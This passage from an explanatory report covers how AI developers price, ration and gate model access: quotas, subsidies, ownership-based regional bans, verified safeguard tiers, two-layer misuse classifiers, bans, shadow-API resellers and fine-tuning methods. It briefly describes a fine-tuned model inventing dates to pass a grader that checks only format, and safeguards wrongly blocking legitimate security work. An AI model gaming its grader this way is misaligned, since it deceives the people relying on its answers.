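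The shortage results partly from how Anthropic chooses to use its chips. Tom's Hardware estimates that at most 27% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on serving paying customers, and most of the rest went on training, research and the company's own use. Anthropic manages its compute as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it divides that pool. A customer may run into a limit because of Anthropic's work on its next model as well as demand from other customers.

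Developers ration the remaining capacity partly by price. Anthropic charges 15 cents for an Opus task in a batch, 30 cents for the same task normally and 60 cents in *fast mode*, which produces output up to 2.5 times as quickly. OpenAI also charges double for speed. Google's priority service costs 1.8 times the standard price, but only accounts in its second and third paid tiers can buy it, according to the website Parameter. A new customer with an urgent job may therefore be unable to pay for priority.

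Providers also ration access with quotas. A *rate limit* caps how many requests or tokens a customer can use in a given period, and a *spending tier* caps the monthly bill. ChangeRadar, a site that tracks changes to AI services, recorded OpenAI's tiers in August 2026. The last column applies the later price of GPT-6.2 Astra to the 50,000-token task.

| Paid to OpenAI so far | Monthly spending limit | Tasks a month at Astra's price |
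|---|---|---|
| $5 | $100 | 167 |
| $50 | $500 | 833 |
| $100 | $1,000 | 1,667 |
| $250 | $5,000 | 8,333 |
| $1,000 | $200,000 | 333,333 |

The spending limits aren't much of an obstacle to a funded research group, since $1,000 of past payments is enough for the top tier. Rate limits are harder to plan around. OpenAI shows its exact rate limits only in each customer's account, so a group can't tell from the public documentation how long an experiment will take. Anthropic has three standard tiers, called Start, Build and Scale, and sends anyone who needs more to its sales team. Google offers enterprise customers *provisioned throughput*, which is capacity reserved in advance.

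Instead of setting quotas, a developer could raise its prices until demand matched supply. Quotas are probably better for a small customer with modest needs, who can keep paying the ordinary price, but they are worse for one that suddenly needs much more capacity, such as a start-up whose product becomes popular overnight. A large company can negotiate for reserved capacity in advance.

Subscriptions make the rationing even harder to see. The customer pays a fixed monthly fee, and the developer decides how much work it covers. An API customer who suspected a change could compare token counts on two bills. ASCII.jp's *ChatGPTの利用枠が“異常な速さ”で減る* collected complaints from October 2026 that the quota shared by two OpenAI products, ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex, was running out unusually fast. One subscriber reported using up a full allowance in 4 minutes and 21 seconds. Another calculated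 that theirs was running out about 5.6 times as fast as before. Nobody had established the cause, and these individual reports don't show that OpenAI reduced the allowance.

Google lets developers use certain Gemini models for free, but it uses their content to improve its products, which it doesn't do with paying customers' content. Those terms may suit a student, but the accountancy firm could hardly send its clients' leases under them. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost Anthropic at most $640 million in the first half of 2026. Anthropic can reduce this subsidy whenever paying customers need the chips.

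### Cheaper tokens and dearer flagships

Whether AI is getting cheaper depends on whether one looks at the price of a fixed level of ability or of the best model on sale. For a fixed level of ability, the price has fallen steeply. *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), from the research institute Epoch AI, tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that could reach each of a set of scores on various benchmarks. Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold.

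*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of running whole benchmarks and found a slower decline, between fivefold and tenfold a year for a given level of performance. It attributes about threefold a year to better algorithms, after adjusting for competition and cheaper hardware. For budgeting, the fivefold-to-tenfold figure seems a better guide than the other study's, because newer models often write far more tokens before they answer and the customer pays for all of them. If the trend continued, a task that costs 30 cents today would cost between 3 and 6 cents in a year. But both studies rely on benchmarks, and a cheap model that matches an older one on them may do worse in actual work.

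The price of the best model on sale has followed a different pattern. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists current and older models, and its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* gives the newest price.

| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | Cost of the 50,000-token task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | $1.25 / $10 | $0.11 |
| GPT-5.2 | $1.75 / $14 | $0.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 / $15 | $0.20 |
| GPT-5.5 | $5 / $30 | $0.40 |
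| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $0.75 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $0.60 |

The task cost almost seven times as much on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as on GPT-5, released in August 2025. Astra belongs to a new top tier above OpenAI's Sol models, so part of the increase reflects a change in what OpenAI sells. The 2023 version of GPT-4 cost more than any of these models, at $30 and $60, so flagship prices fell a long way before they began to rise.

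Models often become cheaper after launch. OpenAI cut the price of its reasoning model o3 by 80% in June 2025, as The Decoder's *OpenAI cuts o3 model prices by 80% and launches o3-pro today* reported. In July 2026 it cut the prices of two GPT-5.6 models three weeks after introducing them. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI credited more efficient serving, and also mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models. Both explanations are plausible, since efficiency allows a developer to lower its prices and competition gives it a reason to do so.

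Some of these cuts are temporary. OpenAI lowered GPT-5.6 Sol from $5 and $30 to $4 and $20 for an initial three months, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Cuts GPT-5.6 Sol Prices For Developers*. Google's prices for Gemini 3.8 Flash will double on 1 January 2027. Anthropic planned to raise Sonnet 5 from $2 and $10 to $3 and $15, but cancelled the increase and made the introductory price permanent. If a firm bases its own prices on a promotional rate, its costs can later double without any change to its product.

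Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites data from the investment researcher Morningstar showing that the price of processing text with AI fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents. If this is an average over what customers buy, some of the 97% fall comes from people switching to cheaper models. There is evidence of switching on the developer platform Vercel, where open models handled more than half the text traffic in August 2026, up from 13% in April. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending there, so many customers apparently use cheap models for bulk work and pay for an expensive one when the task is hard.

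### Why a hard task can still cost more

Customers also ask for longer tasks as models improve. An *agent* is a model that works in steps, using tools and reading the results, and at each step it usually has to read everything that came before. If each step adds k tokens, an agent that takes n steps reads

k × n(n + 1) / 2

tokens in total. With 2,000 tokens a step, a 50-step task involves 2.55 million input tokens, which cost $10.20 at Opus's ordinary price. A 100-step task costs $40.40. Doubling the length of the work quadruples the bill, before counting any output.

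Caching makes long tasks much cheaper, because most of what the agent reads at each step is text it has already read. At Anthropic's cache prices, the 50-step task costs about $1 and the 100-step task about $3. This may be why developers have been cutting the price of cached input so much. OpenAI cut it by 60% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, but cut its other prices by only 20%. Someone who moves from a single question to a 100-step project still pays more, even if the price of every token has fallen.

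For this reason OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that "pricing tokens doesn't make any sense", according to the cloud-cost company CloudZero. He wanted buyers to look at the price of a completed task. He was right, though the argument also suited OpenAI, which was launching an expensive model that day. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have the same input and output prices, yet OpenAI says Astra scored higher on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at 5% of Fable's cost. OpenAI chose and ran this comparison and had an interest in the result, so the gap on other work may be much smaller. Still, any gap between two models with the same token prices means that those prices are a poor guide to what a buyer will spend.

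A buyer can estimate the price of a finished task from the cost of an attempt, a, the cost of checking the result, v, and the probability that an attempt succeeds, q:

cost per finished task = (a + v) / q.

This assumes that the checker catches every failure and that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. Suppose a Haiku attempt costs 0.75 cents and succeeds half the time, an Opus attempt costs 30 cents and succeeds 95% of the time, and a person paid $30 an hour needs one minute to check each result. A finished task then costs $1.02 with Haiku and 84 cents with Opus. Opus costs 40 times as much per attempt but less per finished task, because the person's time costs more than either model. If software can do the checking for almost nothing, Haiku is much cheaper.

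### Credits and subsidies

Developers and governments also give free access, usually to researchers and students. In 2025, OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offered up to $1,000 of API credit for studies of responsible AI deployment, and Anthropic's AI for Science programme offered up to $20,000 over six months, mainly for biology. At GPT-6.2 Astra's price, $1,000 would pay to process about 1,000 research papers once. That is enough for a pilot study, but an experiment that repeats each test hundreds of times could use it up in a day.

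The US government's main effort is the National AI Research Resource, or NAIRR, which the National Science Foundation began as a pilot in January 2024 with ten other federal agencies and 25 outside partners. Researchers and educators can apply for computing time, data and models, but generally only if they are based in the United States. OpenAI pledged up to $1 million of model access for work on safety and the effects of AI on society, plus up to $250,000 for historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions. Microsoft pledged $20 million of cloud credits. The first round, in May 2024, supported 35 projects, mostly with time on government-funded supercomputers. This computing time helps with work on activations and gradients, which an ordinary API doesn't allow.

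Education deals reach far more people. California State University agreed in 2025 to pay about $17 million over 18 months for ChatGPT accounts for more than 500,000 students and staff, or less than $2 per person a month. Estonia arranged access for about 20,000 secondary-school students from September 2025, along with training for their teachers. These figures count the people who could use the model and don't measure whether they learned more with it.

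Credits cost a developer less than their face value when it has spare chips. If serving takes about 15% of revenue, as it did at Anthropic, a $1,000 grant costs roughly $150 to serve. When capacity is short, the same grant may displace a customer who would have paid the full $1,000. Subsidised users are therefore likely to be among the first to lose capacity in a shortage, unless the developer has promised it to them by contract.

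### The same price on a smaller income

API price pages generally list one price in dollars for customers everywhere. OpenAI's Business plan cost $20 per user a month in August 2026, according to ChangeRadar. A year's subscription, at $240, is about 0.3% of average income in the United States. In July 2025 the World Bank classed a country as low-income if its national income was $1,135 per person or less. The plan would take 21% of a year's income for someone at that threshold. A thousand of the 50,000-token tasks would take 26% with Opus, but less than 1% with Haiku or Luna. For individuals in the poorest countries, cheap small models matter much more than discounts on flagship models.

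Consumer plans sometimes vary by country. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced a cheaper subscription in India, ChatGPT Go, at 399 rupees a month (less than $5). From November that year, it offered new subscribers 12 months free. The offer covered only the chat product, so an Indian software firm building on the API still paid the ordinary price.

Low wages also change which model is worth buying. In the earlier example, Opus was cheaper per finished task because of the wages spent checking Haiku's failures. If the checker earns $3 an hour instead of $30, a finished task costs about 12 cents with Haiku and 37 cents with Opus. The two models cost the same per finished task at a wage of about $19 an hour. A firm in a poorer country may therefore choose the weaker model even when it can afford the stronger one, unless the weaker model cannot do the work at all.

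## Deciding who may use the model and for what

To get access, the accountancy firm from earlier sections has to be able to pay, be in an eligible country, have acceptable owners and want the model for something the developer permits. The table lists the usual checks in roughly the order a customer meets them.

| Check | Purpose | Cost to legitimate users | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
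| Supported countries | Keep the service out of places that pose legal or security risks | Everyone there loses access, whatever their reasons for wanting it | Steady use from barred countries through third parties |
| Ownership | Stop barred companies from using foreign subsidiaries | Firms must show who owns them, and staff can lose access because of a shareholder | Barred groups keep working through affiliates |
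| Identity | Link an account to a real person or firm | Lost privacy, and exclusion for people without the right documents | Many accounts that behave like one customer |
| Access tiers | Reserve risky abilities for people with a good reason to use them | Applications, delays and refusals | Approved accounts do work that nobody approved |
| Use policies | Tell customers what they may not do | Compliance work, and caution about harmless uses | Customers can't predict the developer's decisions |
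| Classifiers | Block or flag individual requests | Wrongful refusals and slower answers | Flags multiply but confirmed misuse doesn't |
| Account review | Find patterns and correct the classifiers' mistakes | Strangers may read private content | A growing backlog |
| Sanctions | End misuse and deter more of it | Honest users can lose a service they depend on | Banned users return, or many appeals succeed |

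### Countries and owners

Anthropic allows people to use Claude only in countries on its list. Countries not on the list include China, Russia, Iran, Cuba, Venezuela, Afghanistan and Myanmar, according to 72news.ru's *Создатель нейросети Claude запретил доступ компаниям из России* (2026). A list like this is easy to apply because the developer doesn't have to assess anyone individually, but that also means it excludes students in Myanmar along with military laboratories.

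A country rule is weak by itself because companies can operate across borders. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) said that companies from restricted regions were still reaching Claude, for example through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic was concerned that a government such as China's can compel a company to share data or cooperate with its intelligence services, wherever the company operates. It therefore barred organisations that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were among the companies that might lose access, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

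Anthropic announced new wording for its regional access rules on 8 October 2026, and it took effect on 12 November. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), the rules cover any organisation that is headquartered or legally registered in an unsupported region, or that is controlled or majority-owned by people or entities there. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also forbids customers to give their own end users access that violates these rules, so a company that builds Claude into a product has to consider where its users are.

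Anthropic calls this text a clarification of its existing policy. Some Russian outlets presented it as a new ban, which The Geek's *Anthropic не вводила новый запрет на Claude для россиян* (2026) disputes. The explicit mention of control still matters. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a design studio in Berlin. Multiplying the stakes gives the Chinese company 36% of the studio, less than half. But it can outvote the other owners at both steps, so it controls the studio, and a test of control clearly applies.

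The studio's staff would lose Claude wherever they worked and whatever passports they held. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* describes the same consequence for firms under Russian control. However, as The Geek points out, a Russian citizen living in a supported country and working for an independent local company may use Claude. By contrast, the US directive behind the June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was based on the user's nationality rather than the employer's ownership.

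Barred companies have continued to find ways to get access. These workarounds reportedly break Anthropic's terms but neither US nor Chinese law (The Free Press Journal, *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*), so much of the enforcement falls to Anthropic. It looks for signals such as the time zone on a user's computer. An honest employee on a business trip could produce the same signal, so it might justify a closer look but hardly a ban.

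Anthropic also describes itself as the only frontier developer that refuses to sell to Chinese-controlled subsidiaries outside China. If that is true, a subsidiary that loses access to Claude can often buy a comparable model from a competitor. This makes the rule less harmful to the subsidiary but less useful for security.

### Knowing who is asking

A developer can't reliably apply ownership rules or bans without knowing who its customers are. It may want to learn a customer's identity, for example to confirm that someone works in hospital security as they claim. Or it may only want to recognise someone it has dealt with before, which takes much less information.

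OpenAI lets businesses attach a *safety identifier*, a label for each end user, to their requests. OpenAI can use these labels to tell users apart during an investigation without learning who they are, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026). If one of an app's thousand users asks for help with a chemical weapon, OpenAI can block that user without blocking the other 999. The label is only as reliable as the app's sign-up process, so OpenAI asks businesses in *Safety checks* to stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

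Checking documents would give stronger evidence, but it would also create a store of sensitive records and exclude people without acceptable papers, such as informal research groups with no company registration. Weak checks also carry risks. Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened its registration controls after it linked more than 15,000 users to one campaign to collect training material in July 2026.

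### Offering one model with different safeguards

A hospital's security team and a criminal may both ask a model to find flaws in the same program, and a filter that checks only the request can't tell them apart. Anthropic's policy allows security testing if the system's owner has authorised it, but its automated safeguards may still stop the work. The policy therefore states that a block doesn't by itself mean a user broke the rules. Security professionals can apply to a Cyber Verification Program for adjusted safeguards, and biologists to a similar programme for the life sciences.

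Each request includes an account key, which the developer's servers can use to look up the account's tier. They can then apply that tier's filters, with a higher or lower threshold for blocking an answer. The model's weights can be the same for everyone.

Anthropic offers the same model as two products with different safeguards, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 is open to the public, while Mythos 5 returned first to a few approved defenders after the June suspension. Similarly, OpenAI offers GPT-6 Astra to the public but restricts access to its strongest cyber abilities.

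OpenAI also grants individual exceptions to its rules after considering the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply (*Usage policies*, 2026). An exception covers only the approved partner and use, so a bank with permission to test its own systems couldn't extend that permission to a client.

These arrangements are better than giving everyone the same filter, but they can easily favour large organisations. A charity that wants to secure its website may need the restricted version as much as a bank does, but it has no security department or relationship with OpenAI. Reviewers could reduce this bias by assessing the task, for example by accepting written authorisation from the owner of the system being tested. They would also need to keep monitoring approved accounts, because an employee with good credentials can still misuse a model.

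### When the government approved the customers

In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis" during this preview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which draws on reporting by The Information. The arrangement came out of talks with two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later called Altman to warn OpenAI against going ahead without approval from more agencies.

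An executive order had recently called for voluntary reviews of new models, especially their cyber abilities. OpenAI complied, but Altman wrote that this was "not our preferred long term model" and that the company would look for a more sustainable approach. He hoped for a broader release a couple of weeks later, and the July price cuts suggest the preview was short.

The security case for a review is that it can give defenders access to a model before attackers. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps both groups, but if defenders get it first, they can fix some of the flaws before attackers have the same help. Anthropic itself stressed cyber risks when it introduced Mythos in April 2026 with plans for a phased release, and independent groups confirmed some of those risks. A government may also know about threats to its own networks that a company can't see.

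Under this kind of approval, a small firm that no agency has heard of will probably wait longer than a defence contractor, and it has little chance to argue its case if it doesn't know what officials are looking for. Developers also have trouble predicting what the government will do. According to The Information, officials raised no objection when Anthropic announced the release of Fable, then forced the company to take it offline. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* quotes Politico's description of an "open-ended and confusing regulatory landscape" and notes that the same administration had earlier removed rules requiring safety reviews.

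A delay of a few weeks seems worthwhile if it lets defenders repair important systems. The delay would be easier to justify if the government published its criteria and set an end date in advance. GPT-5.6's prospective customers had to rely on Altman's hope that everything would go smoothly.

### What the rules ask of an ordinary customer

Most customers agree to a use policy and start sending requests without ever dealing with a government reviewer. OpenAI used to check individual applications before they went live, but the change history of its *Usage policies* shows that it gradually stopped. In February 2021, it clarified that developers couldn't build generators of tweets or Instagram posts. In October 2022, it let developers proceed without waiting for approval, as long as they followed the rules. Two weeks later, it stopped asking them to register their applications and relied on automated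 and manual monitoring instead.

This made building a product much easier, but it left each business to work out what the rules mean for it. If a tax app like Keeper Tax ran on Claude, for example, Anthropic's policy would treat advice on a person's deductions as high-risk. A qualified person with the authority to change the advice would have to review it before the user relied on it, and the app would have to tell the user that AI was involved. At $30 an hour, even one minute of review costs 50 cents, more than the 30-cent Opus task in the previous section. The accountancy firm would find the review requirement much easier to meet, since its accountants check their clients' returns anyway.

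Developers set different rules for political uses of their models. OpenAI prohibits using its services for political campaigning. Anthropic has removed its blanket ban on personalised voter targeting and now permits uses such as preparing voter information in different languages, according to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*. Anthropic still forbids deceptive targeting. A local campaign may therefore be able to use one company's model for work that another company prohibits.

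*Be Nice To Claude* (2026), by the law firm Marks & Clerk, warns that a company with a public chatbot may break Anthropic's policy through its users' behaviour, and advises such companies to check whether their own terms cover this. A large company can have its lawyers check, but a two-person start-up may avoid anything that sounds risky, including harmless products that the model's developer would have allowed.

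### Approval for intermediaries

From 20 November 2026, OpenAI's *Usage policies* bring back prior review and approval for one kind of business, the *intermediary*, which gives third parties direct access to OpenAI's models. Intermediaries include model routers, which offer many companies' models through one API, and AI gateways, which pass on an organisation's requests. An app doesn't need approval solely because it uses an OpenAI model for its own features.

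OpenAI published the rule on 21 October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reports that approved services must apply protections that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse and coordinate enforcement with each other. Coordination would stop someone banned by one router from moving to another. OpenAI needs this help because an intermediary's customers, like an app's users, often share one API key.

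The exemption clearly applies to a tax app that sends GPT a receipt and shows the user a deduction. It is less clear whether it applies to a university website where students choose a model from a list and type whatever they like, because the website is an application but its main feature is direct access to models. Given OpenAI's wording, such a university would be wise to ask the company. Existing agreements continue to apply, according to OpenAI's *We're updating our Usage Policies*, so a customer with express permission in its contract keeps it.

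Huxiu compares the prospects of two intermediaries. OpenRouter, which the payments company Stripe announced in August it would buy, offers more than 300 models and charges a 5.5% fee on customer deposits. It seems well placed to meet OpenAI's requirements. Crypto entrepreneur Justin Sun's b.ai, which reported more than two million users in July, attracts customers with blockchain logins and anonymous payments. It would struggle to investigate users it can't identify, so it may have to change its business or stop offering GPT.

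Huxiu also speculates that approval will protect leading intermediaries from smaller competitors. That seems plausible, because compliance staff cost about the same whether a service has a thousand customers or a million. Anthropic already distributes Claude through authorised resellers, and its new policy forbids unauthorised resale. *Anthropic запретила перепродажу и проксирование доступа к Claude* (2026) lists this ban as one of two new restrictions. The other forbids using stolen or false payment details to get paid features.

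### Ten thousand false alarms

Once a customer has access, classifiers check their prompts and the model's responses. When misuse is rare, even a very accurate classifier can be wrong about almost everything it flags.

Suppose customers send 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It produces 95 true flags and about 10,000 false ones. The share of flags that are correct is

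p = rd / (rd + (1 − r)f),

where r is the proportion of requests that are harmful, d is the proportion of harmful requests the classifier catches, and f is the proportion of harmless requests it wrongly flags. Here p is about 0.9%, so roughly one flag in 106 is correct. The classifier makes few mistakes per request, but harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 100,000 to one.

If the developer blocks every flagged request, it wrongly refuses 10,000 requests to stop 95 harmful ones. If it sends each flag to a person who takes five minutes and earns $30 an hour, the review costs about $25,000. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but let more harmful requests through.

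Adding a second layer works better. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes how the company does this for subjects such as biology and self-harm. Small, fast classifiers first flag anything that might be relevant, and a slower reasoning model then examines what they flag. The first layer can be oversensitive because it doesn't make the final decision.

Suppose the fast filter flags 99% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. The slower reviewer then confirms 96% of the harmful requests it receives and 0.1% of the harmless ones.

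| Design | Harmful requests flagged, out of 100 | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Fast filter alone | 99 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Fast filter, then slower reviewer | 95 | 100 | 49% |

The two layers catch as many harmful requests as the single classifier, with a hundredth of the false alarms. Human review of the requests still flagged costs about $490. The slower model adds little expense because it processes only 1% of the traffic. If it costs one cent per request and the fast filter costs a hundredth of a cent, running both this way costs about $2,000, compared with $100,000 to run the slower model on everything.

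Real systems are unlikely to do this well, because the two layers tend to make the same mistakes. Both may flag a toxicologist's question about a poison, for example. If the reviewer wrongly confirmed 5% of the filter's false alarms instead of 0.1%, 5,000 would remain.

Verified tiers can reduce false alarms by relaxing the filter for customers the developer has verified. Suppose a classifier screens 10 million requests and raises 10,000 false alarms. Security professionals send 100,000 of the requests, and the classifier wrongly flags 5% of these because honest security work often resembles an attack. Those 5,000 errors are half of all the false alarms, so verifying security professionals and relaxing the filter for them could remove up to half of the total. The developer can also be stricter with everyone else, since fewer of the remaining customers have a good reason to ask for such help.

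The example also shows why overall accuracy in a published test is of little use. A classifier that never flagged anything would be right about 99.999% of these requests. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard by giving it several policies at once and checking whether it classified each text correctly under all of them. This test is demanding, but its single score doesn't separate missed harm from wrongful flags. Someone deciding whether to use a classifier needs both rates, measured on ordinary traffic, and the extra cost and delay per request.

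### From a flag to a ban

The same arithmetic makes it dangerous to ban accounts automatically. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the accountancy firm's 6,000 monthly requests would produce about six false flags. The firm would have about a one in 400 chance of getting through a month without any. A developer that banned every account after one flag would soon lose nearly all its heavy users.

Account reviewers can learn more from the pattern of flags. If false alarms were independent, the firm would have about a two-in-a-million chance of five or more in one day, so a sudden cluster would deserve attention. But a toxicology practice might get five every day for innocent reasons, so a reviewer has to consider what the customer does. This is easier if the customer explained its work when it applied.

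Anthropic may respond to a suspected violation with a warning, slower service, a suspension or a permanent ban. The milder responses limit the harm from a mistake while the company investigates. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says the company revokes access when it detects someone using its tools to plan or carry out violence. In such cases, waiting for a second incident could be much worse than an unfair ban.

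Some automated sanctions have been hard to reverse. Under OpenAI's *Safety checks*, written for GPT-5, a high-confidence violation can block a safety identifier from all future GPT-5 requests, and OpenAI says it can't currently unblock an individual identifier. The page gives suspicious biological and chemical activity as the current reason for such blocks. If violations continue, the whole organisation can lose access, so a university could lose its service because of a few students.

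In its general policy, OpenAI promises appeals and says it will work to correct its mistakes. According to Huxiu, the company also promised in its October announcement to enforce its rules consistently and proportionately, based on documented behaviour, but gave few details of how this would work. Appeals will matter more as intermediaries coordinate their bans. A user wrongly banned by one router may be able to switch to another, but a coordinated ban could cut them off from OpenAI's models everywhere.

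### What unofficial resellers deliver

People whom the official services turn away, or who can't afford them, often buy access elsewhere. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited what they call *shadow APIs*. These services sell access to well-known models through their own accounts, don't document where they send requests, and ignore the developers' regional restrictions.

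Among 92 projects from papers at two large AI conferences in 2024 whose code called a language model through an API, 21 used at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched for the same web addresses elsewhere and found 17 services and 187 research papers that had used them. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China, where some of the models aren't officially available. Unidentified individuals ran 15 of the services, and four services had shut down by the time of writing.

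They then tested three of the services between September and December 2025. Each claimed to offer the same eight models, so there were 24 combinations of service and model to compare with the official APIs. The largest drop in accuracy, 47 percentage points, was for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered about 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's API but only about 37% through each service.

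Zhang and colleagues checked which models the resellers were really running with a fingerprinting tool, which compares answers to chosen questions with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 combinations failed the test. One service charged the official price for GPT-5 but returned answers that resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

These two results describe different problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three resellers, and the researchers suspect that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or reduced to save money. Some combinations that failed the test performed fairly well. In four of the eleven failures, the fingerprint pointed to a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered.

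The GLM match is also somewhat doubtful. The supposed GPT-5 at two of the resellers scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real one on a difficult mathematics test, while Qwen2.5-7B, another small open-weight model, answered 3% correctly. A model of that size is unlikely to come so close to GPT-5, so the tool may have identified the wrong substitute, or the resellers may have sent different requests to different models.

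The fingerprinting tool's ordinary errors can't account for the overall result. In a trial where the researchers knew which models were running, it wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time. At that rate, it would have flagged about one of the 24 combinations if all had been genuine, but it flagged eleven. But that trial used only six set-ups, and the audit covered only three resellers, so 46% isn't an estimate for the whole market.

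The researchers found no significant relationship between a reseller's price and its loss of accuracy, and concluded that customers can't use price as a guide to quality. With only 24 combinations, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship, but a buyer would still be unwise to rely on one.

A customer also has to trust the reseller with everything they send. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that some resellers collect and sell their customers' requests. It draws on a report by the think tank ChinaTalk, which relied largely on interviews, and nobody has independently verified all of its claims. Huxiu describes a separate test of 428 paid and free services, nine of which inserted malicious code into their responses.

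The damage can spread beyond the researcher who bought the service. A researcher may report that GPT-5 gives unsafe medical advice when the questions were never sent to GPT-5, and others may then build on the result. Zhang and colleagues ask authors to publish the address they used and the date, save the raw answers, and keep checking the service during an experiment.

They don't treat using a shadow API as misconduct in itself, since many researchers can't get or can't afford official access. They would like developers to offer academic prices and sponsored access where the law allows, and suggest that co-authors in supported countries run queries through the official API. Researchers who don't need the best model can use an open-weight one on machines they control, which removes any doubt about which model produced the answers.

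## Offering fine-tuning while keeping the weights

Hosted fine-tuning lets customers change the model, which most of the customers described so far can't do. A customer supplies examples or graded tasks and gets a private version of the model, which stays on the developer's servers. In Shevlane's terms, the developer loosens its controls on modification but keeps its controls on reproduction. The risk is that training can also change behaviour the customer didn't mean to change, such as whether the model refuses harmful requests.

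### When prompting is enough

A customer can adapt a model in simpler ways than fine-tuning. It can put instructions and worked examples in every prompt, or it can use *retrieval*, in which software looks up documents relevant to each question and adds them to the prompt. The accountancy firm should use retrieval for tax rates, because it can correct a document in a minute but would have to retrain a fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning is better for habits that are hard to put into words, such as how the firm's partners sort unusual lease terms into their own categories.

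Google Cloud advises customers to start with prompts, then fine-tune if they have about 100 or more labelled examples and errors keep recurring. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* suggests starting with 50 carefully made examples. If those make no difference, OpenAI recommends rethinking the task or prompt before collecting more.

Fine-tuning can save money by shortening prompts, but the savings are often small. Suppose the firm's prompts carry 4,000 tokens of instructions and examples that a fine-tuned model wouldn't need. At $2 per million input tokens, dropping them saves 0.8 cents a request. If preparing the data, training and testing cost $2,000, mostly in staff time, the firm breaks even after 250,000 requests, or about three and a half years at 6,000 a month. If caching already cuts the price of those tokens to a twentieth, breaking even takes five million requests.

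Fine-tuning pays off much sooner when it lets a cheap model replace an expensive one. If the cost of a task falls from 15 cents to 1.5 cents, the firm would recover the same $2,000 after about 15,000 tasks, or two and a half months. Microsoft reports that Docusign, an electronic-signature company, cut its cost per document by more than 50% and doubled its speed with fine-tuned models. Microsoft sells fine-tuning, so this is probably one of its better cases.

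### Learning from examples, preferences and scores

In *supervised fine-tuning*, the customer supplies prompts with the answers it wants. Training adjusts the weights to make each token of those answers more likely. The quantity that training reduces is

loss = −Σ log p(next correct token | the prompt and the correct tokens so far).

If the model gives the right payment date a probability of 20%, that date contributes about 1.6 to the loss. At 90% it contributes about 0.1.

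Some tasks have no single right answer. For these, *preference fine-tuning* uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. A common method is *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, which minimises

loss = −log σ(β(d⁺ − d⁻)).

Here d⁺ is how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer compared with the original model, and d⁻ is the same for the rejected answer. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the method keeps the model close to the original. Microsoft explains that DPO doesn't need the separate model that an older approach first trains to predict people's preferences.

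In *reinforcement fine-tuning*, the customer supplies tasks and a way of scoring answers. The model tries each task several times, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Google lets customers combine up to 16 scoring functions, which can compare an answer with a known one, run code, or use another model to grade it. The results depend on the quality of the scoring. If the accountancy firm's grader checks that an answer contains a date but not that the date is correct, the model can get full marks by inventing a date.

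| Method | What the customer supplies | Google's typical quantity | Suitable work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Prompts and correct answers | Hundreds to thousands | Classification, extraction, fixed formats |
| Preference | Preferred and rejected answers | Hundreds to thousands of pairs | Tone, helpfulness |
| Reinforcement | Tasks and a scoring method | Dozens to a few hundred tasks | Reasoning with results that software or a judge can check |

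Google's supervised tuning does not train the model's "thinking", and Google Cloud suggests setting thinking to its lowest level or switching it off for tuned tasks. Google's reinforcement tuning also trains the thinking. A customer can combine the two methods, for example by first using examples to teach a strict format and then using scores to improve the reasoning.

### Changing 0.39% of a matrix

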